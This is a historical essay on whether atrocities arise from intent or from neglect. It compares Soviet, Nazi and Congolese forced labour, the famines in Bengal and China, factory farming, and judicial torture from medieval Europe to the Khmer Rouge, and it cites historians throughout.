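The Gulag, or Main Administration of Camps, was the branch of the Soviet interior ministry that ran Stalin's labour camps and colonies. About 18 million people passed through them between 1930 and 1955 (Nakonechnyi 2020, *Factory of invalids*). Most were criminal offenders who eventually left (Alexopoulos 2005, *Amnesty 1945*). In Nazi Germany, the SS ran more than two dozen main concentration camps and over 1,100 satellite camps (Wachsmann, *Concentration Camps*). In the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium ruled as a personal possession from 1885 to 1908, officials and companies mostly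 left people in their villages and forced them to gather wild rubber.

### Who supplied the workers?

The Gulag had little control over how many prisoners it received. Courts and police sent them, and the number depended on Stalin's campaigns against peasants, supposed enemies and petty thieves. Gregory reports in *An Introduction to the Economics of the Gulag* that the Gulag's planners kept expecting the number to fall. In their plan for 1938–42, they forecast fewer prisoners just as victims of the Great Terror, the mass arrests and executions of 1937–38, began to arrive.

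A government that mainly wanted labour would not have shot so many workers. Between August 1937 and November 1938, the Soviet authorities executed almost 700,000 people, as Khlevnyuk recounts in *The Economy of the OGPU, NKVD and MVD of the USSR, 1930-1953*. Many were able-bodied men or skilled specialists, whom the interior ministry badly needed on its own building sites. Meanwhile, the camps received more prisoners than they could put to work, and production fell behind plan. Khlevnyuk concludes that politics took priority over economics.

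The historian David Nordlander takes the opposing view that economic needs determined what the camps did, according to *The Economics of Forced Labor in the Soviet Union* (Ryabova, 2025), a survey of research published in Russia. Both views could be right if people were imprisoned for political reasons and then sent to particular places for economic ones.

The SS camps also began as places of punishment. At first they held mainly political opponents, and the police later sent people from all over occupied Europe. Production became a major aim around 1942, when the war had made labour scarce. According to *Forced Labour*, an educational page on the Holocaust, the camps then had two objectives: genocide and labour for the arms industry.

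In the Congo, forced labour mainly served production. World demand for rubber was growing as cars spread, and Leopold's government treated whole villages as its workforce.

### Who gained from the work?

The Soviet state benefited most from the prisoners' labour. Prisoners built canals, railways and factories, and the Gulag also hired them out to other ministries, which competed for them. Gregory describes a 1950 dispute in which the ministries said the Gulag owed them 125,000 prisoners and the Gulag accused the ministries of withholding 33,000. Camp managers did not keep the profits, but their superiors judged them on whether they met the plan.

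German firms paid the SS a daily fee for each prisoner, commonly 4 to 6 reichsmarks. Most of this money went to the state treasury, and the prisoners received no wages. A firm could send exhausted prisoners back to the main camp and ask for replacements, so it had little financial reason to keep prisoners healthy unless they had scarce skills.

The Congo became a source of great wealth for Leopold from the mid-1890s, according to the introduction to an online edition of Casement's *Report of the British Consul*. His agents earned low salaries plus bonuses that rose with the amount of rubber they delivered. Most stayed only a few years, so an agent could ruin a district and be back in Europe before its rubber ran out. (Soviet managers treated gold deposits in a similar way. On the Kolyma River they mined the richest sites first, and the gold in each cubic metre of sand fell from 19–27 grams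 in the late 1930s to 7 grams in 1946–47.)

### The ration-and-quota spiral

Soviet camps set prisoners an output quota and gave less food to those who missed it. Gregory points out that the hungry prisoners then became too weak to work effectively. In an article for the Hoover Institution, Alexopoulos says that even severely disabled prisoners had quotas and lost food if they fell short.

A made-up example shows how quickly a small shortfall can grow. Suppose that a prisoner who meets the full quota gets 2,500 calories a day and uses all of them, 1,500 to stay alive and 1,000 to work. For each percentage point of the quota that he misses, the camp takes away 20 calories, but the lighter work saves him only 10. Suppose also that each 10 calories of daily deficit lowers his output by one point the following month. If he starts by missing the quota by 10%, this happens:

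| Month | Output (% of quota) | Calories received | Calories used | Daily deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 2,300 | 2,400 | 100 |
| 2 | 80 | 2,100 | 2,300 | 200 |
| 3 | 60 | 1,700 | 2,100 | 400 |
| 4 | 20 | 900 | 1,700 | 800 |

His shortfall doubles every month. If the camp had kept him on the full ration, he would have had 100 calories a day to spare in the first month and could have recovered by the second. Over four months, the cuts reduce his food by 30% and his work by 36%. The spiral starts because his ration falls faster than his need for energy. If the camp took away only 5 calories per missing point, he would recover.

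The camp might still gain overall if the threat of hunger made stronger prisoners work harder. It would also lose little if the police were going to send a replacement in the fifth month anyway.

A foreman could stop the spiral by reporting 100% when the prisoner had done 90%. Prisoners called such padding *tufta*, and Khlevnyuk says it often saved their lives. Their bosses tolerated it because they had to report good results too. Welsh, a social scientist at the University of Helsinki, interprets tufta as resistance to the way the Gulag measured work.

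German camps gave some prisoners extra food for heavy work, but guards and privileged prisoners stole a good deal of what the camps received.

Villagers in Leopold's Congo had to feed themselves, so his officials didn't need to cut rations. The rubber quota caused hunger by taking up the time villagers needed to grow food. In 1904, after the British consul Roger Casement reported on abuses there, Leopold appointed a commission of enquiry. Arthur Conan Doyle quotes its findings in *The Crime of the Congo* (1909). Rubber collectors slept in makeshift shelters in the forest, without their usual food, and had barely two or three days at home before the next demand. The law limited this work to 40 hours a month. The commission's criticism is especially credible because Leopold chose its members.

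The commission's list of official punishments included taking hostages and imprisoning chiefs. The hostages were often women, who did much of the farming, so taking them made food even scarcer. According to *The Belgian Congo*, a textbook chapter, Leopold's soldiers also routinely mutilated and murdered people to enforce the quotas. Some officers demanded a severed hand for every cartridge a soldier used, as proof that he had not wasted it on hunting, which gave soldiers who had gone hunting a reason to mutilate someone.

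### Releasing the dying

Soviet courts could release prisoners early if they were gravely and incurably ill. Camp officials called this *aktirovka*, a word that originally meant certifying that old clothes or machines were beyond repair. Releasing dying prisoners saved food and kept their deaths out of the camp's statistics. In 1945 the head of one regional camp health department told her superior in the Gulag that the death rate in her camps would have been lower if she could have released people a bit earlier.

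Central Gulag records show 1.7 million deaths between 1930 and 1955, about a tenth of everyone who passed through. Nakonechnyi estimates that the camps released about a million sick prisoners and that 800,000 to 850,000 of them died as a result of their imprisonment. That would raise the total to about 2.5 million.

The estimate assumes that 85% of the sick prisoners released during war and famine died. This percentage is an educated guess, but Nakonechnyi has good evidence that it was high. In 1943 the rules allowed camps to release starving prisoners only once their condition was irreversible. Food for the journey, if they got any, provided at most 1,400 calories a day, and civilian hospitals and homes for invalids accepted no more than 3.5% of them. The total would be about 2 million if only 30% of all those released had died, and about 2.7 million if all of them had.

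Alexopoulos estimates a much higher number, 6 million or more. She argues that the camps released hundreds of thousands of dying prisoners in the late 1940s and listed them in reports as "directed to other places of detention". Nakonechnyi found that this phrase referred to transfers within the camp system. He counts about 58,000 medical releases in 1947 and 38,000 in 1948.

Medical release also led to an open conflict between production and punishment. In 1947 and early 1948, camps used it to get rid of prisoners who could not work. Some of them had stolen small amounts of food during a famine, which could carry a 25-year sentence. The justice minister and senior prosecutors complained that the interior ministry cared only about economics and was letting serious criminals go free. They prevailed, and the authorities went from processing 2,895 cases in July 1948 to 680 in September, though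 better food and living conditions may also have contributed to the drop. The interior ministry wanted to stop feeding the prisoners and its opponents wanted them to serve their sentences, so neither side was trying to save them.

The SS murdered many of the prisoners it considered too weak to work. For example, it sent exhausted Jewish prisoners from the chemical company IG Farben's building site near Auschwitz to the gas chambers at Birkenau and replaced them with new prisoners.

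### "Extermination through labour"

After the war, Allied prosecutors used the Nazi phrase "extermination through labour" to describe the camps. The phrase can mean that the SS wanted the prisoners dead and used work to kill them, or that it wanted the work and did not care how many people died doing it.

*Building to Death* (Buggeln 2009) objects to applying the phrase "extermination through labour" to all the satellite camps, because conditions differed enormously between them. We would expect less variation if the SS had wanted to work every prisoner to death, but the variation is compatible with a policy of killing some groups and exploiting others. *Forced Labour* describes such a policy, in which the SS used some prisoners to meet production targets and murdered others for ideological reasons despite the need for labour.

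A massacre in November 1943 fits this description. Over two days, the SS and police shot about 42,000 Jewish prisoners in labour camps in the Lublin district of occupied Poland, many of whom were working for the German war effort. Reserve Police Battalion 101, which had carried out the Józefów massacre, took part. Himmler had ordered the killings after Jewish prisoners revolted at the Sobibor death camp, so he probably saw these workers as a danger. But they had not taken part in the revolt, and killing them all made sense as a precaution only to someone who already regarded every Jew as an enemy. The massacre shows that the SS would give up a large workforce to kill Jews, though shooting them was not extermination *through* labour.

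### How many people died in the Congo?

Historians can't precisely compare the Congo's death toll with those of the camps. Nobody counted the population before Leopold's rule, and the first census, in 1924, was incomplete. It suggested a population of about 10 million, which would mean a fall of about 10 million if 20 million people lived there in 1885, but only about 5 million if the population then was 15 million.

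Even with a reliable figure for the population decline, we would not know how many people Leopold's agents killed, because sleeping sickness and smallpox also killed many people, others fled, and women had fewer children. Coerced labour made some of these losses worse, since hungry people who sleep in the forest are more likely to fall ill and less likely to have children.

### Did the Gulag pay?

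The Gulag held about 2% of the Soviet workforce, by Gregory's estimate, but around one in five construction workers in 1940 and 1951. It also produced nearly all the country's gold and diamonds. Historians who think it helped Soviet industry argue that free workers would have demanded high pay to live in the Arctic, and that the state could move prisoners quickly from one project to another. Fear of the camps may also have made people outside them work harder, a benefit that would not appear in the Gulag's accounts.

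Khlevnyuk replies that many of the projects were not worth building. At least 100,000 prisoners at a time worked on the White Sea–Baltic Canal, which operated at 44% of its capacity in 1940 and 20% in 1950. The state spent 3.3 billion rubles on an Arctic railway to the town of Igarka but never finished it, and many people died building it. Khlevnyuk thinks the camps partly caused such waste, because officials with a large supply of apparently cheap workers did not bother to ask whether a project made sense.

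Ryabova reports that most researchers in Russia consider the camp economy inefficient, though a minority disagree and good data for comparing it with the free economy are scarce. The Gulag's managers seem to have doubted the camps' efficiency too. Ertz's *Trading Effort for Freedom* analyses a scheme they had long favoured, which shortened prisoners' sentences if they met or exceeded the plan. The camps lost their best workers, who left early, and the interior minister, Lavrenty Beria, abolished the scheme in 1939. By September 1950, camps holding more than 27% of all prisoners were using it again, and that year the government introduced wages in most camps.

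Within weeks of Stalin's death in March 1953, Beria, once again in charge of the ministry, proposed scrapping nearly half of its construction programme by value. The government agreed and decided to release about 1 million of the 2.5 million prisoners. This suggests that Soviet leaders did not think the economy needed so many prisoners.

### When production restrained cruelty

Economic need protected prisoners when they were hard to replace. The Arctic camp at Norilsk supplied nickel for the war, and getting new workers there was difficult. In 1942 and 1943, about 25% of the prisoners in Soviet camps died each year, but only about 5.5% of those at Norilsk, according to Borodkin and Ertz in *Coercion versus Motivation*. Part of the difference is because doctors chose healthier prisoners to send there. Releasing sick prisoners before they died would also have lowered the recorded death rate,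 but Norilsk released few of them, so this probably explains little of the difference.

But even at Norilsk, the demand for nickel made life harder in another way. The camp's production workers averaged 349 working days in 1942.

Production made cruelty worse when the people in charge gained from immediate output and did not have to pay to replace workers who died or became too weak to work. This could happen even if they did not want anyone to suffer. Leopold's agents, the German firms that hired prisoners, and many Soviet camp managers were all in this position.

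Regimes gave up useful labour when they regarded the workers as enemies. Stalin's executions of 1937–38 and the massacre near Lublin are the clearest cases. Both are evidence against a purely economic motive, but they do not prove that the regimes wanted suffering for its own sake. Leaders who kill people they fear may mainly want to be rid of them.

Better technology would do little to end this kind of imprisonment. Machines did 52% of the earth-moving at the interior ministry's sites in 1946 and 88% in 1952, yet the number of prisoners rose from about 1.7 million at the start of 1947 to 2.5 million four years later. The police kept arresting people whether or not the building sites needed them.

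## How much suffering comes from neglect rather than intent?

The managers of Soviet labour camps let prisoners starve but still wanted their work, whereas in a famine the people in power may want nothing from the victims. Suffering counts here as the result of neglect if people could foresee it and had the power to prevent it, but accepted or ignored it. This excludes plagues that nobody knew how to stop, as well as honest mistakes, though such mistakes can be hard to tell from indifference.

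Two famines alone, in Bengal in 1943–44 and in China in 1959–61, killed between about 18 and 48 million people. Neither is in the dataset of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, which leaves out most famines because it is meant to capture intent.

### Why people let others suffer

People often care less about each victim when there are more of them. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014), in *Compassion Fade*, studied how people respond to children in need. In their first two studies, they measured participants' feelings by asking about them and recording bodily reactions. Participants who felt more also put a higher value on saving lives, and compassion seemed to start falling as soon as there was a second child. In a third study, describing several children as more of a single unit reversed the decline. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* cites other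 experiments in which people felt more compassion for one identified victim than for two, three or eight.

These experiments suggest that two million deaths may not feel much worse to most people than 20,000. But giving to a charity is very different from governing a country, so we can't use them to predict how a minister will act.

Distance weakens compassion, because people far away see less of the suffering and hear about it later. When several governments or departments could act, each can wait for the others, and people can die without anyone deciding to let them.

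### Bengal, 1943

Bengal was a province of British India, next to Japanese-occupied Burma. The economist Amartya Sen proposed an alternative to the usual explanation for its famine, a shortage of rice. In *Food, Economics and Entitlements*, Sen (1985) defines a person's entitlement as all the combinations of goods they can legally get by using or trading what they own, including their labour. (He uses the word descriptively, without implying that people deserve no more than this.) People starve when none of these combinations includes enough food. A failed harvest can cause this, but so can a fall in wages or a rise in prices, even when plenty of food is for sale.

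Sen (1981), in *Poverty and Famines*, calculates that Bengal's rice supply in 1943 was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years. It was 13% higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. What changed was the price. The government paid for much of its war spending by printing money, and soldiers, war workers and the people of Calcutta could outbid farm labourers for rice. Records from around Bolpur, in western Bengal, show how badly wages lagged behind. The last column here converts them into kilograms (a seer is a little under one kilogram):

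| Month | Rice price (rupees per seer) | Daily wage (rupees) | Rice that a day's wage could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1941 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 2.5 kg |
| November 1942 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.9 kg |
| February 1943 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.9 kg |
| May 1943 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.6 kg |
| December 1943 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 2.0 kg |

In May 1943, a day's pay bought enough rice for one adult and little more, so the family of a labourer who worked every day could still starve.

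People who had to buy their rice suffered most. Between January 1943 and May 1944, 9.6% of fishing families and 4.6% of farm labourers' families became destitute, compared with 1.3% of peasants and sharecroppers, who grew their own. This fits Sen's explanation but also a severe shortage, because people who buy their food go hungry first in either case.

A lot therefore depends on the supply figures. In letters to The New York Review of Books in 2011, the historian Tauger objected that Sen relied mainly on crop forecasts, which missed the damage from brown spot, a fungal disease. Sen replied that he had used figures that the Famine Inquiry Commission corrected after the famine, and that the crop data on the disease came from research stations in only two of Bengal's 27 districts. But according to Tauger, the commission corrected the area under rice and kept the forecast yield per acre. If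 so, its correction could not have captured the disease, which would have reduced the yield. Sen also cites a later study by George Blyn, which found a higher yield per acre in 1942–43 than in 1940–41.

In *'Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency'*, Ó Gráda (2010) takes a position between the two. He thinks there was a real shortfall, that nobody can measure it accurately, and that Bengal could have coped with it in peacetime. He also doubts Sen's claim that speculators and frightened consumers kept large amounts of rice off the market. In August 1943, 2,850 officers searched about 250,000 homes and businesses in Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah for hoarded food and found very little.

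This dispute matters less to the question of neglect than it might seem. Sen himself says that ending a famine, whatever its cause, takes a large public supply of food, and the British government could have sent more.

Officials had already made things worse in 1942 by removing rice from coastal districts and confiscating boats that could carry ten or more people, to keep supplies from a possible Japanese invasion force. Losing their boats ruined many fishermen and boatmen. In January 1943 the viceroy, Lord Linlithgow, pressed Bengal to send rice to Ceylon "even if Bengal itself went short". By mid-July he was urgently asking London for food.

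Leo Amery, the minister responsible for India, took the request to the war cabinet on 31 July. The cabinet blamed hoarding. It offered 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley and no more than 50,000 tons of Australian wheat, which would go to Colombo, in Ceylon, and wait there for instructions. On 24 September it decided that it could not divert ships to bring in more grain before the next Indian harvest.

Distance and divided responsibility both contributed. Sen observes that officials recognised the famine less at each step from the districts to Calcutta, New Delhi and London. Under a plan from Delhi, the rest of India was to send Bengal 370,000 tons of rice in a year, but only 44,000 tons arrived in the first seven months. Neighbouring provinces restricted exports to protect their own supplies. When a Bengal minister told an all-India conference in July that a very great famine had begun, the other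 delegates applauded a suggestion that the only problem was hoarding.

Insensitivity to numbers is harder to blame. Photographs of the starving in *The Statesman*, a Calcutta newspaper, made world headlines, and the cabinet still refused in September. Amery wrote in his diary that Churchill considered the starvation of "anyhow under-fed Bengalis" less serious, at least for the war, than that of "sturdy Greeks". So some of the neglect came from a low regard for these particular victims, which more vivid reporting might not have changed.

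Until July, ministers could say they had mistaken a famine for hoarding. After that, they had a clear warning and kept the ships for the war. Ó Gráda calls the famine "the product of wartime priorities", which seems right because none of the cabinet's plans depended on Bengalis dying.

### The Great Leap Forward

Between 1958 and 1961, Mao's government tried to rapidly industrialise China and collectivise its farming. The resulting famine killed 16.5 to 45 million people, almost all of them in the countryside. The government had banned private trade in grain and controlled who ate it, so markets can't explain these deaths.

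*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) estimates that the countryside still had about 2,330 calories per person per day after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, and that people needed only about 800 to survive. The official harvest figures behind this estimate may be too high. But for shortage alone to have caused the famine, the state would have had to take 73% of the harvest, several times what it reported. The food must therefore have been very unevenly distributed.

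Meng and colleagues blame much of this on the way the state collected grain. It set each region's deliveries in advance, based on past harvests, and took a larger share from more productive regions. Suppose the state expects one region to grow 400 kilograms per person and another 300, and plans to leave each with 250. It will demand 150 from the first and 50 from the second. If both harvests then fall by a quarter, the first region grows 300 and keeps 150, while the second grows 225 and keeps 175. People in the more productive region end up with less to eat.

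During China's Great Famine of 1959 to 1961, death rates were higher in regions that produced more food per person, which was not true in other years. Meng and colleagues calculate that the government's rigid grain procurement system explains 32 to 43% of the deaths.

Local leaders also contributed by exaggerating their harvests, which led the state to demand grain that did not exist. The government later blamed these officials, along with the weather. Blaming the officials was self-serving, since their careers depended on showing zeal for the government's policies. According to an earlier study by Kung and Chen, which Meng and colleagues cite, radical local politics increased the amount of grain the state took and explained about 16% of the deaths.

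Correcting the reports was dangerous. Officials ran harsh campaigns against peasants they accused of hiding grain, so anyone who said a village had none left risked looking like a hoarder. In the summer of 1959, Mao dismissed his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, who had criticised the Great Leap Forward. That year the state took a share of the harvest about 28% larger than the year before.

Historians disagree about intent partly because the government reacted so late. Deaths peaked in early 1960, but the government did not respond systematically until that summer, and it sent large amounts of grain to the countryside only in 1961. Those shipments used up 30 million tons of reserves, which by the calorie figures of Meng and colleagues could have fed nearly 160 million people for a year, even if they were doing heavy work. Grain exports had also more than doubled between 1957 and 1959, partly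 to pay for industrial equipment.

If Mao and his colleagues knew in early 1960 how many people were starving, they sacrificed those people for other goals. If false reports misled them, the delay was partly a mistake, although they had punished people who might have corrected it. Neither interpretation implies that they wanted the deaths for their own sake. Peasants were the regime's main supporters, and their hunger helped cause another poor harvest in 1960. The survivors were too weak to farm properly and had eaten much of the seed.

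### Farmed animals

Writers on s-risks often cite factory farming as a present-day example of suffering that people accept as a by-product. People slaughter around 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens. Few farmers or shoppers want the animals to suffer, but many prefer cheap meat to paying for better conditions. The animals can't protest, and most shoppers never see them alive.

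Whether this outweighs the human cases depends on how we compare a chicken's suffering with a person's. Some people think equally intense pain matters equally in any species, which leaves open how intense a chicken's pain is. Others think human suffering matters more in itself, or that people suffer in ways chickens cannot, for example by dreading what will happen to their children.

The total depends heavily on how much weight animal suffering gets relative to human suffering. If one farmed animal's suffering counts for a thousandth of a famine victim's, 80 billion animals count for as much as 80 million famine victims every year. If it counts for a millionth, they count for as much as 80,000.

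Horta and Rozas (2024) argue in *Animals and Longtermism* that indifference to animals could in future lead people to use more of them and treat them worse, and could help to expand wild-animal suffering.

### Can people bargain the suffering away?

A reader commenting on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* estimated that wild-animal suffering is between 10^3 and 10^15 times worse than any ideological atrocity. The reader asked why a desire to kill an enemy group should be more likely to shape the far future than a desire to preserve nature for its beauty, suffering included. The estimate is very uncertain, since the top of its range is a trillion times the bottom. But even at the bottom, eliminating 99.9% of wild-animal suffering would leave a remainder as bad as the worst ideological atrocity.

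The essay's defenders replied that people who love nature do not value the suffering in it. Such people might agree to remove the suffering if the landscape stayed the same, or if altruists paid them enough, whereas someone who thinks that wrongdoers should suffer forever would refuse. The defenders also pointed out that people already like to see animals rescued, since videos of a dog saved from drowning get millions of views. This is weak evidence, because such videos usually show one animal, and compassion tends to be strongest for a single victim.

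The defenders argued that anyone who counts famines should also count pandemics, cancer and eventually ageing, all of which advanced technology could end. But nobody in 1943 knew how to cure ageing, whereas governments already had the means to save many of the people who starved in Bengal and China by shipping grain.

The famines support part of the reply. Both governments eventually sent food, and China's did so on a huge scale. Leaders who wanted the peasants dead would have had no reason to empty the country's grain reserves to save them. After 1961 the Chinese government took a much smaller share of the harvest, and China had no more famines. A regime seems much less likely to give up suffering that it considers just.

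But the victims had almost nothing to bargain with. In Sen's account, Bengali labourers starved because what they had to sell no longer bought enough food, and Chinese peasants could not legally trade grain at all. They needed someone powerful to act for them. Amery tried, and so did General Auchinleck, the head of British forces in India, who argued that importing food was at least as important as importing munitions. Even this appeal to the cabinet's military interests failed, because ships were scarce and ministers wanted them elsewhere.

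Future altruists may be richer than Amery was, and relieving suffering may require less sacrifice than diverting ships in wartime. If so, suffering that is a by-product of other goals should be easier to end than it was in 1943. But a government can let suffering continue for years without wanting it, if ending it would mean giving up something the government values more.

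## Why did courts and police torture for confessions?

Unlike the ministers who refused to send ships to Bengal, judges in continental Europe had people hurt on purpose, torturing suspects from the mid-thirteenth century to the mid-eighteenth. Courts supervised the torture, clerks recorded the answers, and jurists wrote long treatises on when the law allowed it. Yet the system grew out of an attempt to protect innocent people, as Langbein (1978) explains in *Torture and Plea Bargaining*.

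### Two eyewitnesses or a confession

Courts once settled serious cases by ordeal, for example with a hot iron, on the theory that God would reveal who was guilty. The Church effectively ended this in 1215. Human judges then had to decide, and the jurists who designed the new rules wanted the same certainty from them. Under Roman-canon law, which drew on Roman and Church law, a court could convict someone of a crime punishable by death or maiming only on the testimony of two unimpeachable eyewitnesses or a voluntary confession. Circumstantial evidence, however strong, was not enough, because a judge would have to use personal judgement to decide what it proved.

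A murderer who acted unseen and denied everything was therefore safe. Courts could not easily get around the rule about eyewitnesses, but they could force a confession. The law came to permit torture once a court had a "half proof", which meant either one eyewitness or enough circumstantial evidence. Jurists assigned fractions of a full proof to particular kinds of evidence.

Suppose someone stabs a merchant at night in a sixteenth-century German town. The watch searches a young weaver's room and finds a bloody knife, which counts as a quarter proof. The court cannot torture him on that evidence alone. Then the watch finds the merchant's silver cups under his bed. They count as another quarter, so the court can now torture him, but it still cannot convict him. Even if a neighbour swore to seeing the stabbing, the court would still need a confession because it would have only one eyewitness.

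The weaver admits the murder under torture. The magistrate must not suggest any details, so he asks what happened to the merchant's missing ring. The weaver says he buried it behind a barn, and the magistrate sends someone to dig. If the ring is there, the weaver has revealed something that, in the words of a German statute of 1532, "no innocent person can know". A day or so later, the court asks him to repeat his confession without torture. If he does, the law treats it as voluntary and the court can sentence him to death. If he takes it back, the court can torture him again. If he never confesses, the court should let him go unless new evidence turns up.

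Suppose that the weaver is innocent, but he shares a room with the murderer and overheard him say where he had buried the ring. The weaver's false confession would pass the test. Langbein describes other weaknesses. A magistrate could give away details through a leading question, even by accident, and some courts barely checked what suspects told them. The second hearing protected almost nobody, because people who retracted soon learned that only a "voluntary" confession would keep them out of the torture chamber.

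Lawyers had known since the Middle Ages that torture tests how much pain people can stand, not whether they are telling the truth. Courts kept using it because their own rules of proof left them no tolerable alternative.

### How witch trials produced witches

In witch trials, these safeguards largely disappeared. The German Jesuit Friedrich von Spee attacked the trials in a book he published anonymously in 1631. In an extract, *A Skeptic Looks at Witch Hunting*, he complains that because witchcraft was an "excepted" crime, judges recognised no limit on how long, how severely or how often they could torture. Courts also usually had no physical evidence, such as a buried ring, to check a confession against, and anyone could invent a story about attending a witches' gathering, or sabbath.

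Spee follows an imaginary suspect, Gaia, through the courts. The judges count a bad life as evidence against her, and a good life too, because witches like to appear virtuous. They execute her if she confesses, and otherwise repeat the torture two, three or four times and may then burn her alive as obstinate. Spee was writing a polemic, and Gaia's case combines many abuses, but a real case from Bamberg three years earlier is very similar.

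The Hanover Historical Texts Project's *The Witch Hunts at Bamberg* prints the court's record of the trial of Johannes Junius, the town's burgomaster, and a letter he secretly wrote to his daughter. On 30 June 1628 the court tortured him with thumbscrews, leg-screws and the strappado, which hauls a person up by the bound hands, but he confessed nothing. According to the record, he confessed on 5 July "without torture, but with urgent persuasions", and in August he "voluntarily" confirmed the confession before the court. Junius wrote in the letter that after the first torture the executioner begged him to invent something, because otherwise they would torture him until he said he was a witch.

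According to the record, Junius saw the chancellor at a sabbath but could not recognise more people because his eyesight was poor. In the letter, he says he told his questioners he had recognised nobody. One of them threatened him with the executioner and asked whether the chancellor had been there, so he said yes. They then made him go through the town street by street, naming people on each.

Junius's account of the leading questions is detailed, and he took a serious risk in writing it, although a condemned man might want his daughter to think him innocent whatever the truth. He also says that six people who had testified against him asked his forgiveness before their executions.

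Some judges thought that several accusations against the same person amounted to full proof. Spee replied that the accusations agreed because they were not independent. He wrote that innocent people under torture name whoever already has a bad reputation, and that court officials leaked the names they heard, so the next prisoners repeated them.

Spee also saw that the trials could go on indefinitely, since each suspect had to name others. If every suspect led to two new arrests, the tenth round would bring in 1,024 people. The trials would die out only if each suspect led to fewer than one new arrest on average. Junius named more than ten people, though the court had probably heard some of the names before. Spee warned that the judges would have to stop or eventually burn their own families. In Bamberg, the chancellor was among the dead. In Würzburg, 400 more people of every rank were so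 strongly accused that they could expect arrest at any hour, according to a letter of August 1629 in the Hanover Historical Texts Project's *The Witch Hunts at Wurzburg*.

### Confessions to order

In Stalin's Great Terror, the state decided how many enemies to punish before the police had identified them. On 30 July 1937 Nikolai Yezhov, head of the NKVD, the Soviet secret police, issued a secret order that vastly expanded the terror, as Orton (2023) explains in *NKVD Order No. 00447 (English Translation)*. Regions received quotas for executions and arrests. The Bukovsky Archive's *Great Terror in Gorky Region (4 Feb ’38*, No 95/III)* (2016) reproduces a telegram sent to Stalin on 4 February 1938 by Yuly Kaganovich, the region's party leader. He reported that the region's troika, a three-man panel that sentenced people without a normal trial, had finished its work within a quota of 9,600,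 and he asked for a larger quota and a later deadline. Four days earlier, the party's ruling Politburo had raised the quotas for 22 republics and regions, according to the Bukovsky Archive's *1937 to 1952*.

Political control over verdicts was not new. Rachinsky (2019) reports that in 1924 the Politburo resolved that the party's Central Committee should consider all political cases that might carry the death penalty before handing them over. An interrogator in such a system had to supply a crime that fitted the decision, without having to find out whether the suspect was guilty, and doing the job well brought rewards. *Apogee*, a chapter on Yezhov's career, describes a ceremony three days before his order at which he and some 120 other NKVD officials received state decorations.

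By January 1939, some regional party secretaries were treating physical pressure on prisoners as a crime. Stalin (1939) sent them a telegram saying that the Central Committee had permitted it since 1937. Translators disagree about the exact wording, but he was plainly defending the interrogators' use of torture.

In *Voices from S-21*, Chandler compares the Khmer Rouge prison with the Moscow show trials of the 1930s. The ECCC found that S-21 staff treated prisoners as guilty simply because they were there. Interrogators had to connect them with the CIA, the Soviet KGB or Vietnam. Bou Meng, who survived, testified that interrogators beat him while asking who had introduced him to the CIA, though he did not know what the CIA was. Duch, the prison's chairman, rejected confessions that lacked detail or failed to name other traitors.

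European law at least offered release to suspects who withstood torture. According to the ECCC summary of Chandler's testimony, Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge had no judges or trials, and S-21 executed even people arrested by mistake, to keep the prison secret. In The Phnom Penh Post's *Duch tells court he knew confessions were untrue*, Duch guesses that 40% of the confessions were true and that 20% of the people accused were "the right suspects". He made these guesses as a defendant, about 30 years after the prison closed.

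### What did the torturers want?

Roman-canon courts officially used torture to obtain proof. They did not need it when they had two good eyewitnesses, and the law did not regard it as punishment because it came before any conviction. Individual officials could have other motives. Spee says that some inquisitors received several thalers for each person they burned.

Other torturers want information, which may be useful even if no court ever hears it. A magistrate who demands the names of accomplices partly wants this. The Americans who defended torture after the attacks of 11 September 2001 also wanted information. *Does Torture Work* (Hajjar, 2016) describes how they imagined a captured terrorist who knew about a coming attack. The medieval safeguard of checking what a suspect says would often fail in such a case, because an interrogator who expects a bomb to go off within the hour has no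 time to check.

Torture can also be used to intimidate people who hear about it, but this explanation fits S-21 poorly because the regime kept the prison secret, though people may still have been frightened when their colleagues disappeared. Retribution is harder to rule out. Duch spoke of his staff's "class wrath" and "class anger", and people who are sure that a prisoner is a traitor may think he deserves to suffer. But S-21 also had a "cold" group of interrogators who used no violence, and it moved prisoners between the cold and "hot" groups until their confessions were complete, which suggests that punishment was not the main purpose.

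Extracting confessions was not the prison's only purpose, since the staff killed some prisoners without interrogating them. A former interrogator testified that 50 to 60% of the prisoners were never interrogated, although the ECCC found that most were. A desire to kill supposed enemies explains these deaths better than a need for proof or information does.

### Public executions

Torture for a confession, unlike a public execution, did not need an audience. France used both on Robert-François Damiens, who wounded Louis XV with a small knife in 1757. On the day of his execution, officials tortured him to make him name accomplices. Then, in a Paris square, executioners burned the hand that had held the knife and killed him slowly in front of a large crowd.

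The philosopher Michel Foucault opens *Discipline and Punish* (1975) with this execution. In his account, every crime attacked the king as well as the victim, because the law expressed the king's will. The execution restored the king's authority by showing how completely he could overpower a subject. It also displayed the truth of the crime, since the condemned often had to confess in public and the punishment might imitate the offence, as it did with Damiens's hand. Such ceremonies were risky because the crowd could side with the condemned. Foucault thinks reformers wanted more regular and efficient control over people, and he doubts that kindness was their main motive.

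The historian Pieter Spierenburg argues in *The Spectacle of Suffering* (1984) that Foucault makes the change look too sudden. Spierenburg studied executions in Amsterdam and elsewhere and found that the authorities gradually gave up mutilation and the display of corpses, while better-off people became more disgusted by both. But public executions continued in much of Europe well into the nineteenth century. This slow change suggests that feelings about other people's pain mattered more than Foucault allows.

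Even a cruel public execution doesn't necessarily show that people wanted suffering for its own sake. If Foucault is right, the pain was a means of displaying power. But a crowd or a judge could easily have thought the pain was deserved, and we can't tell from the ceremony which reason mattered more.

### Why did judicial torture end?

The traditional explanation for the decline of torture is the influence of Enlightenment writers, especially Voltaire and Cesare Beccaria, whose *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764) condemned it. In *Inventing Human Rights* (2007), the historian Lynn Hunt argues that eighteenth-century readers also learned from novels to identify with people unlike themselves, which made torture harder to accept.

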